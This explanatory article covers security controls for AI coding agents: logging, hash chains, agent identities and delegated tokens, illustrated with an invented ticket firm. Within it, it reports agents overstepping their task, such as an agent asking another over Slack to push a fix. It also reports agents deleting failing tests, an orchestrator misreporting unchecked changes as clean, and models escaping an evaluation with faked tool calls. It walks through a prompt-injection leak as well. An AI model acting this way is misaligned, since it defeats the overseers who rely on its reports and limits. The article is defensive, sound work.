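# Controls on AI Coding and Security Tools: Access Logs, Separate Identities and Human Approval

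## Repositories, AI tools and what can go wrong

Software companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to write code, look for security holes in it and check it before customers use it. Controls on AI coding and security tools are the permissions, records and approval steps that keep this work accountable. They let a company find out later who or what made a change, what a tool read while making it, who checked the result and who approved it. Most of these controls are older than AI. Companies built them for human programmers, who also make mistakes, lose passwords and sometimes deliberately harm their employer. AI tools make the controls harder to apply because they produce far more changes, and because text from almost any source can influence what they do.

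The example throughout is an invented firm that sells concert tickets online. It employs two developers, Marta and Joel, and one security engineer, Hanne. It uses one coding agent, an AI system that reads the firm's code, edits files and runs commands to complete a task. It also uses one AI security scanner, which reads code to find vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and may propose fixes. The firm's most sensitive software is its payment service, which charges customers' cards and sends refunds.

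### One change, from request to production

A customer complains that a refund of £12.50 arrived as £12. The firm keeps its code in a repository on GitHub, a platform owned by Microsoft. In its glossary, GitHub compares a repository to a project's folder, and says it contains all the project's files and stores each file's revision history. Joel records the complaint on GitHub as an issue, which is a task with its own discussion thread, and assigns it to the coding agent.

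The agent works on a branch, a parallel version of the repository, so it does not touch the code that customers are using. It finds the line that drops the pence, corrects it and saves the work as a commit, an individual change to one or more files. Git, the program underneath GitHub that tracks changes, records who made the commit and when, and gives it a 40-character ID. Git calculates the ID from the content, so if anyone alters the change afterwards, the ID changes. This later allows a person to approve one exact version of a change.

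Next the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to add its commit to the firm's main branch. The pull request shows the lines the agent added and removed, and it triggers automated checks. Some of these build the software, turning the code and the outside packages it relies on into a program that can run. Others test the program, scan it for vulnerabilities or look for passwords left in files. Developers call the automatic building and testing of each change continuous integration, or CI.

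Marta then reviews the pull request. She can comment, ask for changes or approve. Hanne has protected the main branch, so GitHub blocks the merge until the required checks pass and the required review is in place.

Merging adds the commit to the shared code, but customers still lose their pence until the firm releases the new version. Releasing means putting it on the servers that customers use, which developers call production. Some companies release automatically after every merge, so for them the merge is the last chance to stop a bad change. The example firm releases its payment service in a separate step.

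Nearly every step needs a credential, a secret that a computer system uses to identify an account and determine what it may do. A password is a credential, and an access token does the same job for a program. A deploy key gives access to a single repository and belongs to that repository instead of to a person. Anyone who has a credential can do whatever it permits, and the system usually cannot distinguish the owner from someone who stole it.

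### Four kinds of tool

Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* describes early coding assistants as help with small jobs such as suggesting lines, completing functions or spotting errors. A developer keeps or discards each suggestion and commits the result under their own name, so the assistant may leave little or no trace in the repository.

According to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, current coding agents run commands, install packages, use the network and push branches on their own. Many developers also switch on a setting that accepts every step automatically, which leaves the agent with all of the developer's permissions and very little supervision. GitHub restricts its own Copilot cloud agent, which can push to only one branch and cannot approve or merge a pull request. Two equally skilled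 agents can therefore carry very different risks, depending on what their accounts allow.

A security scanner produces findings, which are claims that particular code is vulnerable. To do this, it needs only permission to read code. Older scanners match code against fixed rules, while an AI scanner can also follow how several parts of a program work together. The number of findings can be very large. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in its essay *When AI builds itself* that one model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a single project, and that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to fixing them.

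An AI reviewer reads pull requests and comments on them or, at some firms, approves them. Approval is much riskier because a mistake can let a flaw into the shared code, while a wrong comment wastes a developer's time. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, describes having several agents with different narrow subjects review each pull request, so that one can catch what another misses. He also cites Intercom, a customer-service software company, which automatically approves 19% of its pull requests.

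One product can belong to several of these kinds. GitHub's agent, for instance, scans the code it writes and gets an AI review of it before finishing a pull request. So it is safer to sort tools by what their accounts are allowed to do than by what their makers call them.

### How much code AI writes

The highest published figures come from Anthropic. In an article online by August 2026, Clinton says Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges. The company reported this number itself, and it sells Claude.

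Anthropic has at least explained how it counts. It says it could attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged to production in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company considers this measure cautious because its tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic processes rather than people. Its leaders have also spoken of 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

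Anthropic gave a newer figure in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, stating that Claude wrote over 90% of "contributions" to its code in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company did not define a contribution and conceded that no third party had verified several of its operating metrics. The increase from 80% to 90% could reflect real growth, a different unit of measurement or both.

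Other companies' numbers are lower, though they come from different dates. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the figure at 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code. Six months later, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, Pichai said the percentage was no longer meaningful because AI now influences nearly every line that Google ships.

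Researchers outside these companies have found smaller shares, partly because they study a broader population and partly because they measure different things. A study in the journal *Science* estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions by US developers on GitHub. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 129,134 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, such as a co-author line on a commit, and estimated that between 16% and 23% of projects had adopted a coding agent. This estimate doesn't measure how many lines the agents wrote.

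The growth in agents' share of pull requests is clearer than the exact figure. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that, by GitHub's own count, agents started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

All these changes still need checking, and the review work builds up. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but with agents, reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and a larger share of changes was sent back for revision. This gives firms a strong incentive to review less carefully or to hand some reviewing to another AI.

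### Four failures

Suppose Marta asks the agent for a page where customers can download receipts. The agent's code checks that the customer has signed in, but not that the receipt belongs to that customer. Any signed-in customer who changes the number in the web address can read a stranger's receipt. This is an ordinary coding mistake that people made long before AI. The tests pass because the agent also wrote them, and they only cover customers opening their own receipts. OWASP warns that tests from the same agent that wrote the code give no independent assurance, and that agents sometimes get a failing check to pass by deleting the test.

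The relevant control is independent checking, which consists of tests that the agent cannot change unnoticed, a security scan and a review by someone other than the author. It is based on separation of duties, the rule that no single party can both make a sensitive change and authorise it. These checks catch only some mistakes. Anthropic reviewed past incidents on its claude.ai service and concluded that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them.

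Prompt injection is a different problem because it is deliberate. Someone places text in material that an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one run of text, with no reliable barrier between them. For example, the ticket firm might automatically turn customers' bug reports into issues. One report could describe a broken seating plan and also contain an instruction, hidden by its formatting, to send the payment service's passwords to an outside address. If Joel asks the agent to fix the issue, the agent receives the whole text, including the part he can't see, and may follow the hidden instruction.

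GitHub removes hidden text of this sort before its agent receives an issue. That helps, but the filter would not remove an instruction in plain view. Limiting where the agent can send data is more reliable because the limit still works if the agent follows a malicious instruction. According to Clinton, Anthropic runs its coding agents on remote machines that can connect only to approved destinations, so an attacker has only a few monitored routes for getting data out.

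A credential that permits too much can do damage even when every tool works properly. Suppose Hanne sets up the security scanner in a hurry. It only needs to read one repository, but the token she gives it can also change all the firm's repositories and release the payment service. Months later, an error message prints the token into a log, and somebody copies it and can now rewrite the code that charges customers' cards. If the token had been read-only, the leak would still have exposed the firm's source code, but the thief could not have changed anything. The control is to give each tool its own identity, with the fewest permissions its job requires and credentials that expire soon.

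Narrow permissions are not always enough, as Anthropic found with an agent that investigates faults in the company's live systems. According to Clinton, the agent could only write new documents, post in company channels and read production logs. It could not release a fix. After a model upgrade, and without being told to, it messaged a second Claude instance on Slack, one that could write code, and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate, which holds changes until a person accepts them, caught the attempt.

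Here the agent exceeded its task, and Clinton doesn't mention any attacker or injected text. Each of the three permissions looks harmless, but the right to post messages gave the agent a way to use another agent's powers. Clinton concludes that a company should limit what an agent can access and do, because it cannot rely on a model to follow its instructions, and that an agent's access includes the other agents it can reach. His evidence is one undated episode from his own company, which shows that this can happen but not how often.

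In a more everyday case, an agent fixes the missing pence and, in the same pull request, edits the release file, which controls how the payment service goes live. Reviewers tend to look for the change they asked for and skim the rest, which OWASP calls the most common way for review to fail with coding agents. It advises reading every file in the pull request and naming a specific reviewer for the sensitive ones. At the ticket firm, Hanne must approve any change to the release file, even in a pull request titled "Fix rounding in refunds".

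## Logging what an AI tool reads and does

When one of these controls fails, someone has to work out what the tool did by reading logs, which software writes automatically as things happen. A log entry is a sufficient action record if a person who wasn't there can use it to establish, without asking the tool, who acted, for whom, on which code, with what authority, when and with what result.

Suppose Joel asks the coding agent to repair a seating plan, and along the way the agent opens a file containing the ticket firm's refund rules. A sufficient record of that one read would look like this:

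| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Acting identity | The coding agent's own account |
| Person it acts for | Joel |
| Repository and revision | Payment service, at one exact commit ID |
| Operation | Read the refund rules file |
| Permission relied on | Token 118, read access to the payment service |
| Result | Succeeded, 212 lines returned |
| Time | 2 October 2026, 10:41:07 UTC |

A log needs separate fields for the agent and the person. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a study of a financial-technology startup where an agent submitted approvals through the tech lead's account. A log with only one name field would attribute those approvals to the tech lead.

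Files change, so without the revision Hanne could learn that the agent opened a file but not whether the file contained a password that day. The permission field shows whether the access itself was a mistake, for instance because the agent used a token that Hanne had issued for a different job. The result field should also record refusals, because Hanne would want to know that an agent tried to open a password file even if it failed and did no damage.

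GitHub's audit log, a list of events in a company account, covers most of these fields. According to GitHub's *What are audit logs?*, an entry shows the actor, repository, action and time. For an agent's actions, GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* also lists a flag marking the actor as an AI agent, the person who started the work and the ID of any session. Entries can also include the access token's ID and scopes (the token's permissions), according to GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization*. GitHub doesn't mention the revision or the result in its general description of an entry, so Hanne may have to find them elsewhere.

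### Why Git history does not show reads

Git's history consists of commits, and reading a file doesn't create one. When a person or an agent clones a repository, Git copies the files and their history to another machine without changing the original. A fetch, which downloads whatever is new since the last copy, doesn't change the original either. If a thief clones the payment service and commits nothing, the history won't show the theft.

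GitHub can still log the clone, because its servers have to answer the request. Once the code is on Joel's laptop, he or any program running there can open the files without contacting GitHub again, so GitHub has no record of those reads.

### Four sources and their gaps

The platform audit log is most useful for administrative events, such as a new member, a changed permission or a private repository that becomes public. It also lists what agents do on GitHub's website, such as opening a pull request. GitHub's *Investigation tools* states that the log doesn't include page views or repository browsing, so it won't show that someone read secret code in a web browser and copied it by hand.

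Clone and fetch events fill part of this gap by recording which account copied a repository and when. However, a clone normally copies every file, so the event can't show which files anybody read. An agent that cloned the payment service to fix one line leaves the same clone event as one that read all of it.

Programs can also read code through GitHub's API, the interface that lets them send requests to GitHub. GitHub logs these requests only if the company using it turns that logging on. Even then, the log excludes requests to public repositories, according to GitHub's *Audit log streaming of API requests is generally available* (2025). Of the remaining requests, it includes only those to "security relevant endpoints", according to GitHub's current documentation.

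An agent's session trace is far more detailed. It records the agent's prompts, tool calls, results and permission decisions in one run, so it can show each file the agent opened and each command it ran. It covers only that agent, though, and it can be incomplete. If the agent runs a script that reads forty files, the trace may contain only the command and what the script printed. Very long entries can also lose text, because GitHub trims streamed Copilot records to fit a 1 MB limit and marks them as truncated.

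Endpoint logs come from security software on a laptop or server, and network logs come from the systems that carry its traffic. Both also cover programs unrelated to AI, and the agent doesn't write them. They can show that a program started, a file changed or a connection went to a certain address, but they rarely show what request led to it. Because most internet traffic is encrypted, network logs usually show where data went and how much was sent, but not what it contained.

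GitHub keeps different types of records for very different lengths of time. The periods below apply to GitHub Enterprise Cloud, its plan for large organisations. They come from GitHub's documentation in late 2026 and, for agent sessions, from *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (GitHub, 2026).

| Event | How long GitHub keeps it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to settings, access and membership, and agents' actions on the website | 180 days | The log displays three months unless the user sets a date range |
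| Clones, fetches and pushes | 7 days | Available through the API or a stream |
| API requests to private repositories | In the company's own streamed copy | The company must turn this on |
| Copilot prompts, responses and tool calls | 48 hours through the API | Preview feature, mainly for companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts |
| Viewing a file on the website | Never recorded | None |

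Stolen code may not turn up for months, so seven days is a short time to keep the events that matter most in a leak. A company can keep them longer by streaming the audit log, which means GitHub continuously sends a copy to storage the company controls. GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* explains that a stream contains only activity from the day the company turns it on. If Hanne turns it on after discovering a leak, she can't recover the records of last month's clones. She can also lose events if she pauses the stream for more than seven days, because GitHub holds them only that long.

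Smaller companies may not have the choice, because GitHub says customers on its Free and Team plans can't view Git events or API activity.

### Finding out why an agent did something

OpenAI (2026) describes how it combines two of these sources when its own staff use Codex, its coding agent. Codex can export the user's prompts, decisions on whether to allow a tool call, the results of tool calls, its use of MCP servers (programs that connect an agent to outside tools and data), and the network proxy's decisions to allow or block a connection. It sends these records through OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework that many monitoring tools accept.

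OpenAI argues that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened and leave the security team to guess why. For example, an endpoint alert might show that Codex packed a folder on Joel's laptop into one file and tried to upload it. Someone stealing data might do this, but so might a developer who needed to send a sample to a supplier.

At OpenAI, an AI triage agent responds to such an alert by checking the matching Codex logs for the original request, the tools Codex used, the approval decisions, the results and any network decision. It then gives its analysis to the security team, which has to distinguish between expected behaviour, harmless mistakes and activity that needs escalating. If Joel had asked for the upload and approved it, the alert would probably be harmless. If nobody had asked, and the instruction came from a web page that Codex had just read, Hanne would be dealing with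 a prompt injection.

This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and it doesn't include how many alerts the triage agent handles or how often the agent is wrong. OpenAI lets a second model approve some requests automatically, so each approval record has to show whether a person or a model made the decision. The triage agent also reads logs that contain whatever text Codex read, so an instruction injected into that text could reach the triage agent too. The security team therefore needs access to the raw records as well as the agent's analysis.

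Since March 2026, each commit by GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has included a link to the logs of the session that produced it, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Copilot is the commit's author, and the person who gave it the task is the co-author. If Marta doesn't understand a change while reviewing it, she can follow the link and see what the agent was doing. GitHub also signs these commits, so a reviewer can check that nobody has altered them.

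The link doesn't help when an agent only reads code, such as the refund rules, because there is no commit to start from.

Anthropic collects records whether or not any code changes. Clinton writes that every automated approval, tool call and message between agents goes to the company's SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers logs from many sources and raises alerts. The company treats its agents as a new kind of insider threat, like an employee who might misuse legitimate access. Logging messages is sensible given the episode in which one agent asked another over Slack to push a fix, because a log of each agent's file access would have missed that request. GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, can also stream its agents' activity into a company's audit records, according to GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026).

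### Detecting a changed log

An agent that can write files, or an attacker who has taken control of it, may be able to edit the agent's log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Abdo and Brom mention Madatha's proposal to use one for coding agents' logs.

A hash function, written H, turns text of any length into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character produces a completely different value, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two texts that give the same one. Call the log's records `r_1`, `r_2` and so on, and choose a fixed starting value `h_0`. The logging software then calculates a hash for each record:

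`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)`

The symbol `||` joins two pieces of text end to end. Each hash depends on the current record and the previous hash, so it also depends on every earlier record. In Git, each commit's ID similarly depends partly on the ID of the commit before it.

Say the log has five records, and `r_4` shows the agent sending the refund rules to an outside address. An intruder rewrites `r_4` to look like a routine test. When Hanne recalculates the chain, her value for the fourth record differs from the stored `h_4`, so she knows that someone has edited the log.

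A more careful intruder deletes `r_4` and `r_5` together with their hashes. The three remaining records still match `h_1`, `h_2` and `h_3`, so the shortened log passes the check, and nothing in it shows that records are missing. The intruder could also rewrite `r_4` and recalculate `h_4` and `h_5`, because the formula is not secret.

Both tricks fail if the firm has saved `h_5`, labeled as the fifth record's hash, somewhere the agent can't write, because the shortened log has no fifth hash and the rewritten log has a different one. This protects records only up to the last saved hash. If the firm saves one every ten minutes, an intruder can still remove up to ten minutes of activity. A hash chain also can't reveal an action that the logging software never recorded.

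### Tracing a leak

On Monday 12 October, a customer sends Hanne a link to a public website showing the firm's refund rules, the secret code that determines which refunds go out without a human check. This example assumes the firm uses GitHub Enterprise Cloud and has streamed its events since the spring.

Hanne begins with the Git history. The leaked text matches a version that Marta merged on 1 October and replaced on 8 October, so nobody could have copied it from the shared code before 1 October. Someone could still have copied it after 8 October, because a clone includes old versions.

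She then searches the platform audit log, following the advice in GitHub's *Investigation areas* for when a company's data appears outside the company. She finds no repositories that became public, no unexpected new repositories and no new webhooks (which automatically send information to another address). This makes it unlikely that somebody published the repository by mistake, but someone could still have opened the file in a browser.

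The clone and fetch events show that four accounts have copied the repository since 1 October: Marta's, Joel's, the coding agent's and the security scanner's. The agent made its clone on 2 October. GitHub would have deleted that event by now, so Hanne can see it only because of the stream. All four accounts had the file, but these events don't record which of them opened it.

The agent's session trace records what it read and did. Joel had asked the agent to repair the seating plan. At 10:39 it read a customer's bug report that contained an instruction to upload the refund rules "for diagnosis". It opened the refund rules file at 10:41 and ran an upload command at 10:42, and the tool reported success.

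Hanne checks this against logs that the agent couldn't write. The endpoint log shows that the agent's process started an upload program at 10:42. The network log shows a connection to the same public website a second later, with slightly more data going out than the size of the file. The network log doesn't contain the file, but the three records match on the time, the program and the destination. If the network log had shown a blocked connection, Hanne would have had to look for another route the file could have taken.

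Hanne now has a good explanation of how the code got out, but she still can't list everyone who read it. Marta and Joel could have opened their local copies at any time. If the scanner runs on its maker's servers, Hanne would need that company's logs too.

### What logging costs and what it cannot prove

By the time Hanne has worked this out, the refund rules have been public for ten days. The investigation still helps because she can change the rules and remove the bug report before another agent reads it. An alert about the upload could have started the investigation on 2 October, but only a block on unfamiliar destinations would have kept the code inside the firm.

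The trace that solved the case is also a new risk because it may contain a second copy of the secret file and everything Joel typed. GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise* warns that detailed capture can include source code, file contents and commands. For this monitoring, GitHub leaves every category of capture off by default, and a company can choose to record only the account name, the computer's user account and the machine name. Recording only those would have protected Joel's privacy better, but Hanne would not have found the bug report. A reasonable compromise is to record identities and actions everywhere, capture full content only for sensitive repositories, and let very few people read it.

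The law can require companies to keep logs as well as to delete them. Kainan and Hershman (2026) explain in *Agentic process evidence* that the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly one on data protection, provides otherwise. The duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest, and it doesn't automatically cover tools that developers use to build other software.

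Deleting personal data can break a hash chain, because Hanne can't recalculate a hash without the original record. The firm can avoid this by chaining a hash of each record instead of the record itself, so that `h_i = H(h_(i-1) || H(r_i))`. It can then delete the record `r_i`, keep its hash `H(r_i)` and still check the rest of the chain.

The volume of events is also a problem. GitHub already expected Git events to make up most of any company's log when it announced streaming in *Audit log streaming is now in public beta* (2021), and coding agents have since added many more. Nobody can read all of them, but an investigator rarely has to. Hanne started with one file and one date, which narrowed the clone events to four accounts. Searching is much less useful before anyone suspects a problem, so a company also needs alerts and people who check a sample of ordinary decisions, as people at Anthropic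 do.

A harder problem is that some of the evidence may come from the agent under investigation. The software around a model can record that the model requested a file and received it, but the model's explanation of why it requested the file is only more generated text and may be wrong. So when OpenAI speaks of recovering intent, the records can reliably show what the user asked for and approved, while the agent's motive remains an inference.

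Abdo and Brom show how unreliable self-reporting can be. They studied nine pieces of work in seven projects, all of which they ran themselves using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An orchestrator agent gave tasks to other agents. After each group of tasks, it compared the current files with an earlier inventory to find changes that no task had declared, and its instructions required it to stop if it found any.

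The orchestrator ran this check, judged the outcome and wrote the log entry. It reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped work in only four of those. When Abdo and Brom read the entries, they found other undeclared changes that the orchestrator had recorded as clean or absorbed into a new inventory. The study is small and has no comparison group, so it can't give a general error rate, but it shows why a program that the agent can't influence should run the comparison and write the result.

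Even a transcript can contain false information. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated security evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Kainan and Hershman, an independent review found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The incident was unusual, so the figure is weak evidence about everyday coding, but the finding is still a good reason to compare a trace with endpoint and network logs, as Hanne did.

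### JFrog's proposal

Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing the packages developers build. In October 2026 they proposed attaching a signed statement to each commit, so that a company can find and check the sessions that produced a change before accepting it.

Software connected to the agent would record every session that edited the code. After the commit is created, it would hash each session log and sign a statement containing the hashes and the commit's ID. The statement must identify the agent software, its version and an accountable owner. In the general format, listing the model, the tools and any human reviewers is optional.

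A central registry would store the logs and the statement. Before a merge or release, a gate would fetch the statement, verify the signature and check each log against its hash. If the statement were missing or a log didn't match, the gate would stop the change. This partly answers the complaint that logs come too late, because the company would use them before the code goes live. It also reduces the damage if somebody deletes the statement, which a signature can't prevent, because the gate would then stop the change.

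Hanne could also search the registry in the other direction. If the firm discovered that one of its agent's tools was malicious, Hanne could list the sessions that used it and then find the commits those sessions affected.

All this depends on the software that collects the logs. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature proves who produced a statement, but not that its contents are true or complete. If the collector didn't capture a session, the statement won't include it. They also want the log store and the signing key kept where the agent's tools can't reach them. The Hugging Face incident illustrates why, since the agents exchanged forbidden messages through an internal installation of Artifactory, JFrog's own registry product.

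JFrog has a commercial interest in a design with a registry at its centre. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but don't report on them in use, so they offer no evidence of how many bad changes the gate would catch or how many good ones it would delay. For software development, their statement also starts from a commit, which makes it less useful for tracing leaks. At the ticket firm, it would have led Hanne to the right session only if the agent had also committed its repair to the seating plan.

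## Giving each AI agent its own identity

The log entry for the refund rules had separate fields for the coding agent and Joel. A platform can fill in both fields only if it can tell the agent and Joel apart, so the agent needs an agent identity, meaning an account or credential that belongs only to it. Agents often lack one because the quickest way to set up an agent on a laptop is to let it use the accounts the developer is already signed in to.

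### Three ways to give an agent access

Suppose Joel wants the agent to fix a page on the ticket firm's website. He could let it use his login, or Hanne could create a separate account for it. She could also set up delegated access, where the agent acts on Joel's behalf under its own identity and the platform records both identities.

| | Joel's login | The agent's own account | Delegated access |
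|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the log | Joel | The agent | The agent, acting for Joel |
| What the agent can reach | Whatever Joel's credential permits | Whatever Hanne gave the account, no matter who asks | Depends on the platform; the safest rule is only what both can reach |
| Who can revoke it | Joel or Hanne, but Joel loses that credential too | Hanne, without affecting any person | Hanne can stop the agent for everyone or only for Joel |

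*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls the first arrangement impersonation and describes the program as "indistinguishable" from the person it impersonates. If Joel's account deletes a branch, Hanne can't tell from the platform's log whether Joel or the agent did it.

When an agent uses a person's login, a flaw in the tool can also expose that person's access. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Q Flaw Enabled Cloud Credential Theft via Malicious Repositories* describes a flaw in Amazon's coding assistant, since patched, that put developers' cloud credentials at risk. OpenAI has also fixed a flaw in Codex that could have exposed GitHub tokens.

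Giving the agent its own account corrects the name in the log, but it can also let people get information from code they aren't allowed to open. Suppose Hanne uses the agent on the payroll repository, which Joel can't open. If Joel asks the agent to summarise the payroll code, it can do so because its own account has access. Security engineers call this kind of program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The log would name only the agent, so Hanne wouldn't know who had asked. Delegated access can solve both problems if the platform checks Joel's permissions as well as the agent's.

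### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab identifies agents through "composite identity", which it introduced alongside an integration with Amazon Q (GitLab, 2025). According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, a single token combines a service account (an account for a program) with the person who started the task. GitLab allows the agent's request only if both have access to the requested resource.

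If `P` is the set of actions the person may take and `A` is the set the agent's account may take, the agent's effective permission is their intersection, the actions that appear in both sets:

`E = P ∩ A`

Suppose the ticket firm moves to GitLab. Joel can write to five repositories: the website, the mobile app, the payment service, the seating plans and the customer emails. Hanne has given the agent write access to two repositories, the website and payroll.

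| Repository | Joel | Agent's account | Agent working for Joel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Write | Write | Write |
| Mobile app, payment service, seating plans, customer emails | Write | None | None |
| Payroll | None | Write | None |

The agent can therefore write to only one repository for Joel. It could have written to five with his login, or to two with its own account, including one that Joel can't open.

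The same rule applies to roles. GitLab gives the service account the Developer role, so the agent works for Marta as a Developer even if she has the more powerful Maintainer role.

This would have prevented the leak of the refund rules. The hidden instruction in the bug report was to upload a file from the payment service, and here the agent's account has no access to that repository. But composite identity wouldn't stop a hidden instruction to change the website, because Joel and the agent can both do that.

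The intersection can also grow without Joel noticing. If Hanne adds the agent to the mobile app because Marta wants help there, tasks that Joel starts can reach the mobile app too, even if he has never used the agent on it. When an administrator who can open every project starts a task, only the agent's own memberships limit which projects it can reach.

GitLab doesn't use composite identity for its chat assistant in the browser and code editor, or for scheduled automations. Scheduled automations run on a service account alone because no person starts them, so that account's role is the only limit on what they can do.

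GitLab also warns investigators not to confuse permission with use. A project's member list shows that the agent had access to the project, and a session record shows that the agent ran and for whom. Hanne would need further logs to find out what data it requested, and one of the main logs omits Git operations such as cloning.

GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a guide for the company's own programmers, explains how GitLab assigns credit for an agent's work. A Git commit has two name fields, author and committer. When the agent pushes a commit for a user named Joel, GitLab names the agent as author and Joel as committer. The merge request, GitLab's term for a pull request, goes under Joel's name because GitLab normally prevents people from approving their own merge requests. If the agent were the author, Joel could ask for a change and then approve it himself. Since version 19.3, GitLab's audit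 log has named both parties, in the form "coding-agent on behalf of @joel".

### How Copilot signs its work

GitHub instead lists Copilot as the commit's author and the requester as co-author. The signature on each commit matters because Git accepts any name in the author field, so anyone could make an unsigned commit in Copilot's name.

Copilot can push to only one branch, which depends on how the task starts. If Joel mentions Copilot in a comment on an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch. Otherwise, it can push to a new branch that GitHub creates with a name beginning `copilot/`. Copilot can't run `git push` or other Git commands directly, and the repository's branch protection still applies.

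GitHub also lets only people with write access to a repository start Copilot there, and it hides everyone else's comments from the agent. A stranger therefore can't change a public project by asking Copilot to do it. This prevents the most obvious kind of confused deputy, but it is narrower than GitLab's rule, which compares the permissions of both parties each time the agent requests something.

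### A token that names two parties

GitLab's and GitHub's arrangements work on their own platforms. A company that wants a more general method can use OAuth, a widely used family of standards for giving programs limited access to accounts. One of these standards, by Jones and colleagues, describes how a program can exchange one token for another that can name two parties.

Joel has a token that identifies him, and the agent has one of its own. The agent's software sends both to the firm's authorization server, the system that issues tokens, and asks for access to the website repository. The server checks both tokens. Joel's may include a `may_act` field, which lists who may act for him. If everything is in order, the server issues a new token containing something like this:

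```
{
  "aud": "code-platform",
  "sub": "joel",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" },
  "scope": "website:write",
  "exp": 1790938800
}
```

The first `sub` (subject) identifies Joel as the person the agent is working for, and `act` (actor) identifies the agent doing the work. `aud` is the system that should accept the token, and `scope` is what the token permits. `exp` is when it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970, here 11:00 UTC on 2 October 2026. If the software had sent only Joel's token, the server couldn't have recorded a delegation, and the agent would have appeared to be Joel.

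Naming the agent in a token doesn't automatically limit what the agent can do. The standard leaves most decisions about permissions to whoever runs the system, so a careless administrator could issue a token that names the agent but still gives it all of Joel's permissions. To get GitLab's result, the firm has to apply the intersection rule itself.

An agent may also pass part of its work to a second agent. The second agent's token can then nest one `act` claim inside another, with the current actor outermost and earlier ones further in. An investigator can read the whole chain, but under the standard, systems must not use the earlier actors to decide on access. Suppose the first agent can't open payroll and the second can. The chain would show that the first agent was involved, but it wouldn't stop the second from opening payroll on its behalf. The authorization server would have to prevent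 that by narrowing the second agent's token when issuing it.

The chain also misses any request that agents make outside the token system, such as the Slack message from Anthropic's fault-finding agent.

### Credentials for a single task

The authorization server can issue a token that covers a single task and expires soon afterwards, instead of one that works for months. One example token in the standard lasts 60 seconds. Composite tokens lasted an hour in an early GitLab design.

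A short lifetime is useful partly because cancelling one token doesn't necessarily cancel others that came from it. If Hanne cancels Joel's token at 10:15, the agent's token may keep working until 11:00 unless the firm has built a way to pass the cancellation on.

A token's expiry time may not show how long an agent's access lasts, though. A program can refresh GitLab's composite tokens, exchanging an expiring token for a new one without asking the person again. When Hanne compares tools, she should check how long an agent can keep renewing its access as well as how long each token lasts.

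### NIST's unfinished work

Companies don't yet have one accepted way to do all this. McGuinness (2026) writes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards provide useful parts, including the `act` claim, but no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person across different kinds of token. His proposed solution is an individual draft, not an adopted standard.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on practical guidance through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The project began publicly in February 2026, when NCCoE published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and requested comments on applying existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity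 and authorization*.

NIST followed this with two blog posts. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need the same identity foundation that people and other software already have. In October, Booth (2026) set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. As Biometric Update summarises them, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. A person should become involved when the stakes are high, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions.

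NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans a detailed practice guide, but in November 2026 NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments, with a draft project description yet to come. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI" because of a September 2026 executive order.) Until the guide is ready, a company can use the principles to question a supplier.

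### Two incidents at Amazon

In July 2025, an attacker added malicious code to the Amazon Q Developer extension, which brings Amazon's coding assistant into a code editor. According to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the extension's build service had an "inappropriately scoped GitHub token". The attacker used this token to commit code to the extension's public repository, and the code then went out automatically in version 1.84.0.

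AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code and released a new version. It says the malicious code reached users but failed to run because of a syntax error, so the attacker's mistake, rather than AWS's controls, protected customers.

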